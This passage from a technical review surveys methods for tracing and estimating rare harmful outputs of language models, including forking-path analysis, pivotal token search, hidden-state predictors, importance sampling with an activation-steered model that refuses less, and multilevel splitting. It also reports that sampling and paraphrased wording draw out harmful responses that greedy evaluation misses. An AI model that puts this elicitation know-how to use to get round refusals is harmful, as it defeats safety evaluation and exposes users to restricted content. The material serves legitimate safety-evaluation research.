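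The researchers reported that 10 to 20 rollouts per branch gave nearly the same number of change points as 30, so the analysis could use half as many rollouts. This comparison favors the smaller samples because the researchers drew them from the same 30 rollouts, so a chance rise in the full set would often appear in the subset too. Fresh rollouts would have been a stricter test.

### What the 5% cut-off leaves out

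None of the seven tasks had a restricted outcome. Bigelow and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a single token might shift a model towards harmful language and that safety evaluations could miss behaviour that appears only after a particular token. In their clearest examples, the competing answers were fairly probable from the start. The 5% cut-off matters much more when a response almost always ends in refusal.

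In the worked example, only the refusing token passes the cut-off at the first position. The analysis would therefore estimate V at the start as 0.001 instead of 0.019, and its 30 rollouts would probably include no restricted responses. The refusal would appear stable, even though 95% of restricted responses begin with the excluded token. Sampling 300 complete responses would reveal the problem, since about six of them should be restricted.

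Under the averaging identity, a token with a probability of at least 5% can multiply V by at most 20. The survival analysis used a threshold equivalent to a difference in V of about 0.42, and V can rise to even 0.42 only if it was at least 0.021 before the token. Where V is below 0.021, these settings cannot detect a fork towards restricted content, except by sampling error, and more rollouts after each branch would not help.

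If an outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, a token that raises V to 0.5 in one step can have a probability of at most one in 5,000. Lowering the cut-off to one in 5,000 would allow up to 5,000 tokens at each position. Far fewer would qualify, because a few tokens usually have most of the probability, but the number of branches would still rise steeply.

The outcome could also become likely through several moderately improbable tokens. Four consecutive tokens, each with a probability of 10%, could raise V from 0.0001 to nearly 1. All four would pass the cut-off, but Forking Paths Analysis branches only one token away from the base path. After the first token, V would be only 0.001, so 30 rollouts would produce an average of 0.03 restricted responses. A search from the greedy response would almost certainly miss this route, even with a lower cut-off.

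The cut-off causes much less error when the base path is itself a restricted response. Suppose the base path in the worked example begins with the 3% token. The estimate before that token would still be too low, at 0.001, but V at the next position, where the prefix includes the token, would be 0.6, so the jump would be clearly visible and only slightly exaggerated. The researcher would need to exempt the base path's tokens from the cut-off, because otherwise there would be no o_t,w for the token under study. A greedy base path rarely needs this exemption because its tokens are the most probable ones.

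### Later uses

The largest later application is *Forking Fast*, by Bigelow and colleagues, which analysed 100 multiple-choice questions with two eight-billion-parameter models. They ran 200 rollouts after each alternative. They branched at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a reasoning model, whose responses were much longer. The analysis took 1.77 billion tokens, about nine million per base path. An autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

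That study provides the best measurements of how the method behaves with many rollouts. It found that most small movements were noise, which is a reason for caution about the original curves, since they relied on 30 rollouts per branch. It also tested ways of smoothing the estimates to reduce the computation needed. But it kept the 5% cut-off, and its outcomes were again answers to multiple-choice questions. One of its forks occurred where the rollouts stopped reaching any answer, which would count as a change in the outcome distribution even if the model's preferred answer had stayed the same. A study of restricted content should therefore label unfinished responses separately, so that a fall in V is not mistaken for a refusal.

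The original paper proposed that a model's internal activations might predict forks with less sampling. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied this for step-by-step reasoning in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They found a clear correlation between the model's uncertainty at a token and how easily they could steer it by changing its activations there. They also estimated the outcome distributions with Forking Paths Analysis, then used linear probes, which are simple models, to predict those distributions from activations. The branching results were the reference for the probes, so any token excluded by the cut-off would be missing from the reference too.

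The substitution test in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* also starts from greedy responses. It generates the continuations at a temperature of 0.7, which would lower the probability of the 3% token in the worked example to about 0.7%. Its results describe forks in reasoning tasks, and neither the greedy responses nor the temperature is suited to finding rare outcomes.

Two other works use the idea only for illustration. *The Direction of Ignorance* presents its three maths problems as forking-path analyses, but uses no rollouts to estimate how often either of the competing tokens leads to the correct answer. The activations also stayed altered after the first different token, so that token may not explain the whole difference between the answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* describes how an analysis could work for the toxic joke discussed earlier and for a multiple-choice question on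 which the model's reasoning settles on one option.

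## Narrowing the search to a few tokens and confirming them

Branching at every position, as Bigelow and colleagues did, uses most of its rollouts in places where V barely changes. A researcher can use less compute by first screening the response for a few candidate tokens, with few rollouts or none, and saving most of the rollouts for confirming those candidates. False alarms in the screen are acceptable because the new rollouts will reveal them, but missed tokens are a bigger problem because the researcher won't return to the positions that were screened out.

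### Pivotal token search

Pivotal token search, from the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), finds a jump in the probability of an outcome by repeatedly halving the response. Microsoft used it to make training data for its language model phi-4, mostly from maths problems, questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. In that work, the outcome was a correct answer, but the same search would work for restricted content if a judge labelled the rollouts.

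The search compares the probability of success before the first token of a complete response with the probability after the last. If the two differ by at least a chosen threshold, the search splits the response and repeats the comparison on each part. It stops splitting a segment when the difference is below the threshold or only one token remains. If the difference across a single token meets the threshold, it is a pivotal token.

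Suppose a 200-token response has one jump and V is constant elsewhere. Eight halvings reduce 200 tokens to one. Each halving produces two segments that share a midpoint and already have estimates at their outer ends, so it requires only one new estimate if the program stores the old ones. The judge's label gives V at the end of the response, so the search needs nine estimates, one at the start and eight at midpoints, compared with 200 for a scan of every position. With five jumps, the search would need at most about 33.

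The search generates less text when the jump is near the end, because rollouts from early positions are longer. If every rollout ends at token 200 and each estimate uses one rollout, the search generates about 400 tokens for a jump near the end and 1,500 for one near the start, compared with about 20,000 for the full scan.

The report's claim that the search finds only pivotal tokens holds if the probabilities are exact, but sampling error can create or hide jumps. Suppose a token raises V from 0.35 to 0.65 and the threshold is 0.2. With 30 rollouts on each side, the estimated difference falls below the threshold about one time in five, and the search may then abandon the segment. Because the search visits few positions, it can use more rollouts at each. With 200 per estimate, the chance of missing this jump in one comparison drops to about 2%. The nine estimates then take 1,800 rollouts,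 compared with 6,000 for a full scan at 30 per position.

The report illustrates pivotal tokens with GPT-4o's solution to a competition maths problem. The researchers ran 529 completions after each token to estimate the probability of success, which was 0.31 at the start. It rose sharply at the word "negative" and fell again at the letter "a", tokens to which the model had given probabilities of 0.31 and 0.12. Neither was the greedy choice, so the greedy response would not have contained this rise and fall. Many other tokens in the solution were less probable than "negative" but had no comparable effect.

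Microsoft paired each pivotal token with an alternative at the same prefix and trained phi-4 to prefer whichever token made success more likely. After this stage, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 53.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.1 to 80.5 on MATH. The gains suggest that the search found useful tokens, but the report doesn't compare these tokens with ones chosen by a simpler method, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

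### Opposite jumps and gradual climbs

The GPT-4o solution also shows how bisection can miss pivotal tokens when a rise and a later fall cancel out. Suppose V starts at 0.3, rises to 0.7 at token 40, returns to 0.3 at token 60 and rises to 1 at token 150. The first split puts tokens 40 and 60 in the same half. V is 0.3 at both ends of that half, so the search discards it and finds only the jump at token 150. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the probability is nearly monotone, meaning that it moves almost entirely in one direction.

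A researcher can reduce the risk by splitting the response into 25-token segments before discarding any of them. This takes eight estimates, and locating a single jump takes five more, for a total of 13 instead of nine. In the example, tokens 40 and 60 would fall in different segments. The search could still miss two opposite jumps within the same segment, such as when a model starts to comply and reverses itself in the next sentence.

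When V climbs gradually, the search returns no token. If V rises by 0.004 at each of 100 tokens, for example, the search detects a total change of 0.4 and starts splitting, but the change across each segment soon falls below the threshold and the search stops. This is correct because no single token is responsible for the climb.

### Why the success-rate filter excludes rare outcomes

To save computation, Microsoft ran the search only on questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard tasks. The same filter on V would exclude every prompt with a probability of a restricted outcome below 0.2, including the earlier worked example, where V is 0.019.

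The reason for the filter applies to ordinary samples but not to responses chosen because they ended in restricted content. If V is 0.01, a token that raises it by 0.2 can have a probability of at most 0.01/0.21, or about 5%, so few sampled responses will contain one. But V rises from 0.01 to 1 over the course of every restricted response to that prompt, and a large part of the rise may happen at one token. The filter is sensible for collecting training data with little compute, but researchers should leave it out when tracing a restricted response they already have.

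For such a response, a researcher can also search for the point where V crosses a chosen level, such as 0.1. V starts below 0.1 and ends at 1, so it must cross that level. If V is below 0.1 at the midpoint, the second half must contain a crossing; otherwise, the first half must. Eight such tests narrow the search to one token, and jumps in opposite directions cannot make it miss a crossing. The result is less informative, though, because V may cross the level several times or during a gradual climb. The researcher still has to measure the jump at the token.

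### Screening by entropy

Entropy takes even less compute, because the model calculates its next-token probabilities anyway. But entropy depends only on those probabilities, not on where each token leads. Two candidates with a probability of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69 whether they are synonyms or opposites. This is why the method flags choices such as "company" versus "company's".

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* uses entropy only to choose positions, then tests them with rollouts. The researchers applied this detector to versions of Qwen3-8B that had to decide whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. For each greedy response, the detector works as follows:

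1. Calculate the entropy at every position and keep the five highest.
2. At each of these positions, take the three most probable alternatives to the token in the response.
3. Substitute each alternative and sample ten continuations at a temperature of 0.7.
4. Find the share of continuations whose final answer differs from the original one.
5. Label the original token a forking token if this share is above 0.5 for any of the three alternatives.

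The procedure uses 150 continuations per response. In the model with the best scores, the most common forking tokens included "different" and "not", while in models trained in other ways they were more often words such as "but", "if" and "because". The researchers conclude that the best model had learned the reasoning pattern of the task. However, some of these tokens may have stated the answer, because the task has a yes/no answer and calling two facts "different" largely settles it.

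The detector also lacks a control, because it never samples continuations that keep the original token. Suppose that 40% of continuations reach a different answer whichever token the model uses. The choice of token then has no effect, yet each alternative has a 17% chance that at least six of its ten continuations reach a different answer. With three alternatives at each of five positions, the detector would find at least one forking token in about 93% of such responses. Sampling continuations from the original token would show that they reach a different answer just as often.

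Substitution removes synonyms from the list, but it can't restore a position that entropy has excluded. In the sample used in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, one token in five exceeded the entropy cut-off, so a 200-token response might have about 40 positions ranked above the first token of the worked example, and the detector tests only five. Entropy is a poor screen for rare restricted outcomes because a model that almost always refuses usually has very low entropy at the point where the refusal starts.

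### Predicting the outcome from hidden states

If a model's hidden states (its internal activations at each token) contain information about how a response will end, a small classifier could estimate V from them without any rollouts. Zur and colleagues trained probes that gave some support for this on reasoning tasks.

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to predict harmful responses from the hidden states just after the first token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answered prompts from five safety benchmarks, and three judge models labelled the complete responses. The researchers kept only the responses on which all three agreed. They trained a linear classifier on each layer they used, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. They then kept the activations with the largest weights, averaged those that behaved alike, and trained a small neural network on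 the combined results.

On the HarmEval benchmark, the predictor classified about 79% of Llama's responses correctly. A text classifier trained on the first ten tokens got about 60% right, apparently because it labeled every response harmless. The hidden states after one token were therefore more useful than ten tokens of text, at least for these classifiers.

The results for Qwen on the same benchmark are less impressive than they appear. ForeSight had an accuracy of 98.9% and an F1 score of 83, compared with an F1 of 57 for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses that are flagged, and the paper seems to average it over the harmful and harmless classes. But the scores of several predictors are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful. If that was the test set, ForeSight caught the one harmful response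 and raised one false alarm.

The average F1 also fell when the training and test prompts came from different benchmarks, from 73 to 52 for Llama and from 77 to 63 for Qwen. Random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced test set. A researcher should therefore train and check a predictor on the kind of prompt under study.

ForeSight predicts the label of one response, not V. If V after the first token is 0.6, even someone who knew V exactly would predict the label correctly only 60% of the time. This limits accuracy, but a classifier can still learn V, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the classifier's output equals the true probability. To check whether a classifier has learned V, a researcher can run rollouts from prefixes where the predicted value is about 0.3 and see whether about 30% end in restricted content.

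Another difficulty with using such a classifier to find tokens is that the benchmarks mainly test whether it can tell risky prompts from safe ones, because each prompt contributed one response. A classifier could do this well while ignoring the first token, and it would then show no jump at any first token. Wang and colleagues found that their classifier was less accurate on the state before the first token, and they take this as evidence that the token adds information. But they had trained the classifier on states after the token, so a general difference between the two positions could also explain the drop. A fairer test would compare several first tokens after the same prompt.

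The researchers also edited the hidden states while keeping the first token fixed. Moving the activations away from the classifier's harmful direction reduced the share of harmful responses from 79% to 70%. A random edit reduced it to 74%, so about half of the drop might have come simply from disturbing the model. Moving the activations towards the harmful direction raised the share only to 81%. These results modestly support the idea that the direction affects the outcome, but they don't identify a token responsible for it.

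### Estimating V at every token

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate, at every position in a response, the probability that the finished response will be safe, which is 1 − V. They used it to control generation. At each step, the model draws several candidate tokens, and the system takes the first one whose estimated V is below a limit. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated V.

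On three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 0.84 to 0.935, from 0.76 to 0.935, and from 0.86 to 0.925. The same judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled the training data and assessed the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's errors.

The researchers then added random noise to the predictions. Even when the noise's standard deviation was twice the predictor's own variation along a response, the shares were 0.945, 0.875 and 0.895, all higher than without the filter. This robustness is useful in a safety filter, but it also means that the filter's success is weak evidence that the predictor is accurate at individual tokens.

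Einbinder and colleagues penalised differences between predictions at neighbouring tokens to keep the predictions stable. A jump is such a difference, so the predictor may understate it or spread it over several positions. They also used focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight and doesn't generally produce true probabilities. For screening, it would be better to train without the penalty and use the output only to rank positions. A researcher using the published method should test a few tokens on either side of each peak.

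Einbinder and colleagues also prove a result about the true V that can help to identify prediction errors. Let V₀ be the outcome probability at the prompt. Among the responses that end harmlessly, the share that ever pass through a prefix where V is above *v* is at most

((1 − v) / v) × (V₀ / (1 − V₀))

Few harmless responses can pass through a prefix with a high V, because most responses from such a prefix end in restricted content. In the worked example, V₀ is 0.019, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.2% for *v* = 0.9. If a predictor goes above 0.9 on 5% of the harmless responses to this prompt, nearly all of those peaks must be errors.

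The proof assumes exact values, so the researchers set the limit for their filter from data. They ran the predictor over harmless responses, recorded the highest estimated V in each, and chose a limit that would affect only a given share of them. The cut-off for a screen can be set in a similar way, by recording the largest predicted rise in each harmless response and choosing a value that only 5% exceed. Some of those rises will be real, because V can rise and fall before a harmless ending, so this cut-off may be too strict. Lowering it does little harm if new rollouts then check the tokens it selects.

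Once trained, the predictor can score every token of a response in a single pass. It can also score tokens that the model didn't sample, which neither bisection nor the entropy of the base path can do. Scoring ten alternatives at each of 200 positions takes 2,000 single-token steps, about as many as generating ten complete responses, so it's practical to include alternatives with probabilities far below 5%.

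### Measuring the jump again

The largest jump in a screen is usually an overestimate, even when the jump is real. Suppose a researcher examines ten tokens from ten different responses, each with a true jump of 0.2. With 30 rollouts per prefix and V near 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13. The largest of the ten estimates will average about 0.40, twice the true jump. Estimating the chosen token's jump again from new rollouts removes this bias, because those rollouts did not affect which token was chosen.

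The estimates used to guide a bisection have the same problem. The search moves toward large estimated differences, so it tends to end at tokens where sampling error has exaggerated the change. A researcher should exclude the search's rollouts from the final estimate.

Having fewer candidates also makes the statistical test easier to pass. Testing five candidates instead of 200 raises the corrected significance level from 0.00025 to 0.01. If V is near 0.5 and each side has 400 new rollouts, an estimated jump of about 0.09 is significant. The whole stage takes 4,000 rollouts. If V is small, that many rollouts may contain hardly any restricted responses, and the researcher will need many more.

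If the judge's error rate changes at the token, new rollouts can't correct for that, so people should also read a sample of responses from each side of the token, including some that the judge labelled harmless.

### Trying several substitutes

A confirmed jump shows that V changes when the response includes the token, but not whether other words with the same meaning would have had the same effect. To find out, the researcher has to replace the token with several alternatives and estimate V after each.

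Suppose the 3% token in the worked example is really two tokens with nearly the same meaning:

| Next token | Probability | V after it | Share of restricted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a refusal | 0.97 | 0.001 | 5% |
| The sampled token | 0.02 | 0.60 | 64% |
| Its synonym | 0.01 | 0.58 | 31% |

Testing both the synonym and the refusing token shows that the important choice is whether to open a refusal. Substituting the synonym changes V by 0.02, so it has much the same effect as the sampled token, while substituting the refusing token changes V by about 0.60. With only the first test, the sampled token would look unimportant, and with only the second, it would seem uniquely responsible. The two synonyms together lead to 95% of the restricted responses, so it makes sense to report them as one choice.

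Apparent synonyms still need testing, because models can respond differently to choices that a reader would consider equivalent. In an example from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, the model could solve an equation either by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to reach the right answer by cross-multiplying. The report notes that pivotal tokens are often choices of this kind, not mistakes. Similarly, a token before restricted content may look harmless and have a harmless synonym with a much lower V.

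Testing only one substitute can also exaggerate a token's importance. An awkward word may disrupt the response and lower V, even though most natural alternatives would have left V unchanged. Reporting V and the next-token probability for every alternative tested is fairer.

Microsoft's search draws its alternatives from rollouts it has already run from the prefix before the token, so the model could have sampled every one of them. In 400 rollouts, a token with a probability of 0.01 will come first about four times, but a token with a probability of 0.001 has only about a one-in-three chance of coming first in any of them. Taking unlikely alternatives directly from the next-token probabilities therefore works better. The researcher can read the alternatives from the old rollouts but should estimate V after each one from new rollouts.

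### Sampled tokens and inserted text

Forcing a token that the model could have sampled doesn't distort what comes after it, because each draw depends only on the tokens before it. Substitution is therefore a valid test even for a token with a probability of 0.001, since the low probability only affects how often the branch occurs.

Longer insertions are riskier. If a researcher inserts a 15-token sentence and the model gives each token a probability of 0.3, the model has about a one in 70 million chance of writing that exact sentence itself. The sentence may also differ from the model's usual style or contradict something earlier in the response. The model might then correct or abandon an idea that it would have continued if it had expressed it in its own words. Rollouts from such a prefix accurately measure V there, but that value may have little bearing on the responses the model normally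 produces.

To test an idea without inserting text, a researcher can sample many continuations and keep those that express it. If one in 50 does, collecting 30 examples takes about 1,500 samples. The researcher then runs new rollouts from the end of the relevant sentence in each example and compares V there with V after sentences that don't express the idea. This takes more compute than inserting text, but the model produced every prefix itself. The examples also vary in wording, so one unusual phrase is less likely to determine the result.

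This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the idea, because continuations that express it may also differ in other ways, such as being longer or more willing to help. Starting all the samples from the same prefix removes differences in the earlier text, but not within the new sentences. Substituting a single token reduces this problem because the prefixes are identical except for that token.

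### When the model returns to the same outcome

Replacing a token may have little effect because the model reaches the same point by another route. Suppose the original token begins a statement of willingness to help, and V is 0.6 after that statement. The researcher replaces the token, but 80% of the rollouts make a similar statement a little later. V is again 0.6 in those rollouts and only 0.02 in the rest. The average after the substitution is

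0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.484

V has fallen by only 0.116, although it is 0.58 lower in rollouts where the statement never returns. The small fall correctly measures the token's effect, because the model would have recovered in most cases, but it doesn't mean that the statement itself made little difference.

*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this problem for whole sentences in a model's reasoning by measuring their resilience through repeated resampling. To adapt this to tokens, a researcher would replace the token, sample a continuation and check whether the same idea reappears. If it does, the researcher would go back to just before it reappeared and sample again, repeating this until the idea stays out of the response or the attempts reach a set limit. An idea that takes many attempts to remove is resilient. Comparing V with and without the idea then indicates its importance better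 than replacing one token does.

The researcher has to define the idea before looking at the outcomes, and the definition must not include the restricted content. If it did, the procedure would reject every restricted continuation and V would fall to zero by construction. Even with a good definition, repeated rejection selects an unusual group of responses. Responses in which the model never expresses willingness to help may be more likely to end in refusal for other reasons, so the difference in V can overstate the effect of the statement.

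Both measurements are useful when a token is part of a longer passage. If V falls sharply after one substitution and stays low, the original token was decisive at that point. If V falls only when the researcher repeatedly removes the same idea, the outcome depends on that idea, which the model can express in several places. Attributing the outcome to the first word of the idea's first statement would make the response look more fragile than it was.

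## Estimating restricted outcomes that greedy decoding does not show

Single-trace tracing examines the tokens or internal activations of only one response. If that is the greedy response and it is a refusal, tracing can explain only the refusal, because none of the response's tokens led to restricted content. In the worked example, the greedy response is always a refusal, but about one in 53 sampled responses contains restricted content.

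### One greedy response against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues measured how much greedy decoding misses. They gave five models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without wording meant to bypass the models' safeguards. For each query they generated one greedy response and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, then counted the queries with at least one harmful response.

| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
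|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of queries that drew a harmful response rose from one to 56. The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. The larger Llama model gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query.

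These figures are shares of queries, so a query with one harmful response in 10,000 counts as much as a query with 5,000. This makes them sensitive to judge error. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would find at least one hit on 63% of the queries even for a model that never produced restricted content. The Olmo result suggests that the judge's error rate was lower. If errors were equally likely on every query, a rate above about one in 50,000 would have produced more hits than Olmo had. At that rate, errors could explain hits on only 18% of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B, far below 74%. But Llama's harmless responses may be harder to label than Olmo's, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

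If V is one in 10,000, the chance of no hit in 10,000 samples is (1 − 0.0001) to the power 10,000, or about 37%, so more than a third of such queries would appear safe. Measuring V with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits, which would require about a million responses to a single query, or 100 million if V is one in a million.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the outcome more often. Each response then receives a weight that corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model, or target, gives to response x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives to it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels the response restricted and 0 otherwise. The estimate from S responses drawn from the proposal is

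estimate of V = (1/S) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The weight p(x)/q(x) is small for a response that the proposal produces much more often than the target does. It is the product of the per-token ratios, so the researcher needs each token's probability under both models. The estimate is unbiased, averaging to V over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every restricted response that the target can.

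Suppose the target begins a refusal with probability 0.9998 and never produces restricted content afterward. With probability 0.0002 it samples another token, after which V is 0.5, so V at the start is 0.0001. A proposal that samples that other token half the time would produce a restricted response in one sample out of four. Each restricted response would have a weight of 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004, so the average estimate would be 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, which equals V at the start. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take 300 responses from the proposal instead of a million from the target.

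The estimate can go wrong when the proposal doesn't favour one of the routes to the outcome. Suppose that V after the refusal is also 0.0001, because the model occasionally reverses itself later. The true V is then about 0.0002. Responses that reach the outcome this way make up only one in 20,000 of the proposal's samples, and each has a weight of about 2. Only 1.5% of batches of 300 would contain one. The other batches would give an estimate of about 0.0001, half the true value, with a small apparent error. In the few batches that did contain one, the estimate would be more than 30 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because these rare, large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates.

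An ideal proposal would produce only restricted responses, in the proportions in which the target produces them. Every sample would then have the same weight, V, and a single one would give the exact answer. At each prefix, this proposal chooses the next token with probability

p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

The fraction on the right is the token's lift. The ideal proposal multiplies every token's probability by its lift, and the averaging identity ensures that the results add up to one. In the original worked example, it would choose the 3% token 95% of the time. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because it requires V at every prefix, but it shows that a good approximation should favour the tokens that raise V and leave the others unchanged.

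### A less safe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues created a proposal by changing the target's internal activations as it generated text, so that it refused less often. A stronger change produces more restricted responses, but it also makes the wording less like the target's, which makes the weights vary more.

The researchers used two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the target. The first mixes the two models' next-token probabilities at every step. If the target contributes a share *a* of the mixture, the ratio p/q at any token is at most 1/*a*. With equal shares, a weight can grow by at most a factor of 2 per token, so its upper bound is about 1,000 after ten tokens and about 10³⁰ after a hundred. The second adjustment prevents further growth by switching back to the target after a set number of tokens. From then on p and q are equal, so the weight stops changing.

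A comment under *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about another estimator, suggests a more flexible rule. The rule would limit how much more likely the proposal can make a whole response than the target does, and switch back to sampling from the target once a response reaches that limit. With a limit of 1,000, the proposal can produce restricted responses at most 1,000 times as often as the target does. If 10% of the proposal's samples were restricted, that would imply a V of at least 0.0001, regardless of the individual weights.

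Angell and colleagues chose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point by the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for selecting a proposal. They generated responses under randomly chosen settings, kept the restricted ones, and weighted them to represent what the target would produce. They then selected the setting that gave those responses the highest average log-probability, which is an estimate of the available proposal closest to the ideal one. They used 10% of the queries to choose one setting for each model, then applied it to all the queries.

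### Accuracy and the effect of rewording

Most estimates from 1,000 samples per query agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold saving, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The selected proposal also had a lower squared error than the alternatives for every target model. In a second experiment, they estimated how often two models were sycophantic or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

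The evidence is much weaker for very small probabilities. The comparison left out queries with no hits in the 10,000 plain samples. A query with a V of one in 100,000 would therefore be included only about one time in ten, and its plain estimate would then be at least ten times too high. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 plain samples cannot check. Another estimate in the same table is exactly zero, but the target may still be able to produce restricted responses that were missing from the proposal's samples.

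The estimates take little enough compute to repeat for many wordings of a request. The researchers used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the highest-scoring paraphrase. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so they checked the ranking with plain sampling on 100 queries, drawing 100 responses to each wording. The share of queries with a harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the estimates had identified much riskier wordings. A low V for one exact prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a paraphrase.

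The method requires access to the model's parameters because it changes the internal activations. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning first. The formula extends to reasoning models, but a long chain of reasoning adds many more token ratios to multiply.

### What the switching point could show

The switching point might help find decisive tokens. If a proposal altered only the first few tokens and the unaltered model then completed many of the responses with restricted content, V would already be high after those tokens, at least on the prefixes that the proposal reached. Angell and colleagues searched over several switching points, but they don't report the value they selected for any model in the paper or its appendices.

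An early value would still be weak evidence that early tokens decide the outcome. It would not identify which token mattered, and it would apply to a whole set of queries. It would also depend on how the model was altered. The cross-entropy criterion rewards a proposal for making restricted responses more likely and penalises it for distorting their wording. An early switch could score best because further changes would distort the text too much, even if later tokens still raised V. A late switch could just mean that the alteration was too weak to raise V quickly.

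The samples would be more informative than the setting. After the switch, every response is an ordinary rollout from the target, so a researcher can estimate V at several switching points. The weights would show how likely the target is to reach those prefixes on its own.

### Splitting a rare outcome into stages

Multilevel splitting keeps the original model and breaks the rare outcome into a series of less rare ones. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, dates the idea to the 1950s and gives the basic formula. If each event can happen only after the previous one, the probability of the last is a product:

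P(outcome) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(outcome | last stage)

An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 might consist of four stages, each with a probability of 0.1 given the one before. A researcher can estimate each stage's probability from a few hundred samples by copying the samples that reach a stage and continuing from the copies. Walter works in engineering, where simulating a system's failure can take hours, but the method suits language models well because a model can resume from any saved prefix.

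Walter shows that, in the ideal case, the average number of draws needed to reach an outcome of probability p grows with the natural logarithm of 1/p, instead of with 1/p. Reaching a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 14 draws on average. Estimating its probability to within 10% takes about 19,000 draws, compared with 100 million by plain sampling. In practice, Walter produces each draw with a chain of 20 random steps, which raises the total to about 380,000 evaluations.

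The ideal case assumes that we can sample exactly from the responses that have passed each stage, and that the score measuring progress has a continuous distribution. A single decisive token breaks the second assumption. In the model that samples a first token with probability 0.0002, after which V is 0.5, V jumps from 0.0001 to 0.5 in one step, so there is no intermediate prefix to copy. With 1,024 starting responses, the chance that any of them includes the token is only 18%. Splitting works much better with four successive tokens that each have a probability of 0.1. About a tenth of the responses take the first token, the method copies them, and about a tenth of the copies take the second. Splitting therefore helps most when V climbs through several steps, while importance sampling can also make one very unlikely token common.

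### Weighted Ensemble

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts splitting to text. The method starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and pauses at set intervals to sort the prefixes into groups that should differ in V. It then draws about the same number of prefixes from each group, in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the prefixes drawn.

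For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 equally weighted prefixes look promising. The method resamples 500 prefixes from the promising group, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and 500 from the rest, each with a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198. It then continues all 1,000 with the original model and estimates V as the total weight of the restricted responses.

The estimate is unbiased however the researcher groups the prefixes, but a poor grouping makes it very noisy. The best grouping would use V itself. Liu and colleagues compared the judge's score on the unfinished text with a combination that uses the model's hidden states early and switches to the judge's score later. They reasoned that an early prefix may lead to a restricted response before it contains anything for a judge to detect.

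They tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, with toxic text as the rare outcome. For one prompt, they estimated its probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million plain samples. Each method then used 14,336 samples per run, and the table shows selected results over repeated runs. The last column is the variance of plain sampling divided by the method's variance, so a value above 1 means the method has lower variance. The paper reports this ratio only for its own method, but it can be calculated the same way for the other two.

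| Method | Mean estimate (×10⁻⁵) | Spread of single runs (×10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, hidden states then judge | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.4 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 13% | 0.5 |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.72 | 11% | 0.6 |

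Liu and colleagues emphasise that the mean of their combined version was within 5% of the reference value, but this is partly luck, because the reference is based on only 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of 28%. The averages of all four methods are consistent with it. The savings in samples are more informative, but modest. The best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, and the other methods needed more. The researchers also tried many combinations of hidden states, and the ones reported here are among the better ones.

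The share of runs that returned zero matters more for tracing. Plain sampling with 14,336 samples would find no toxic story about 84% of the time, while the combined version found none only 3% of the time. So splitting can be very effective at finding a response to examine, even when it does little to make the estimate more precise.

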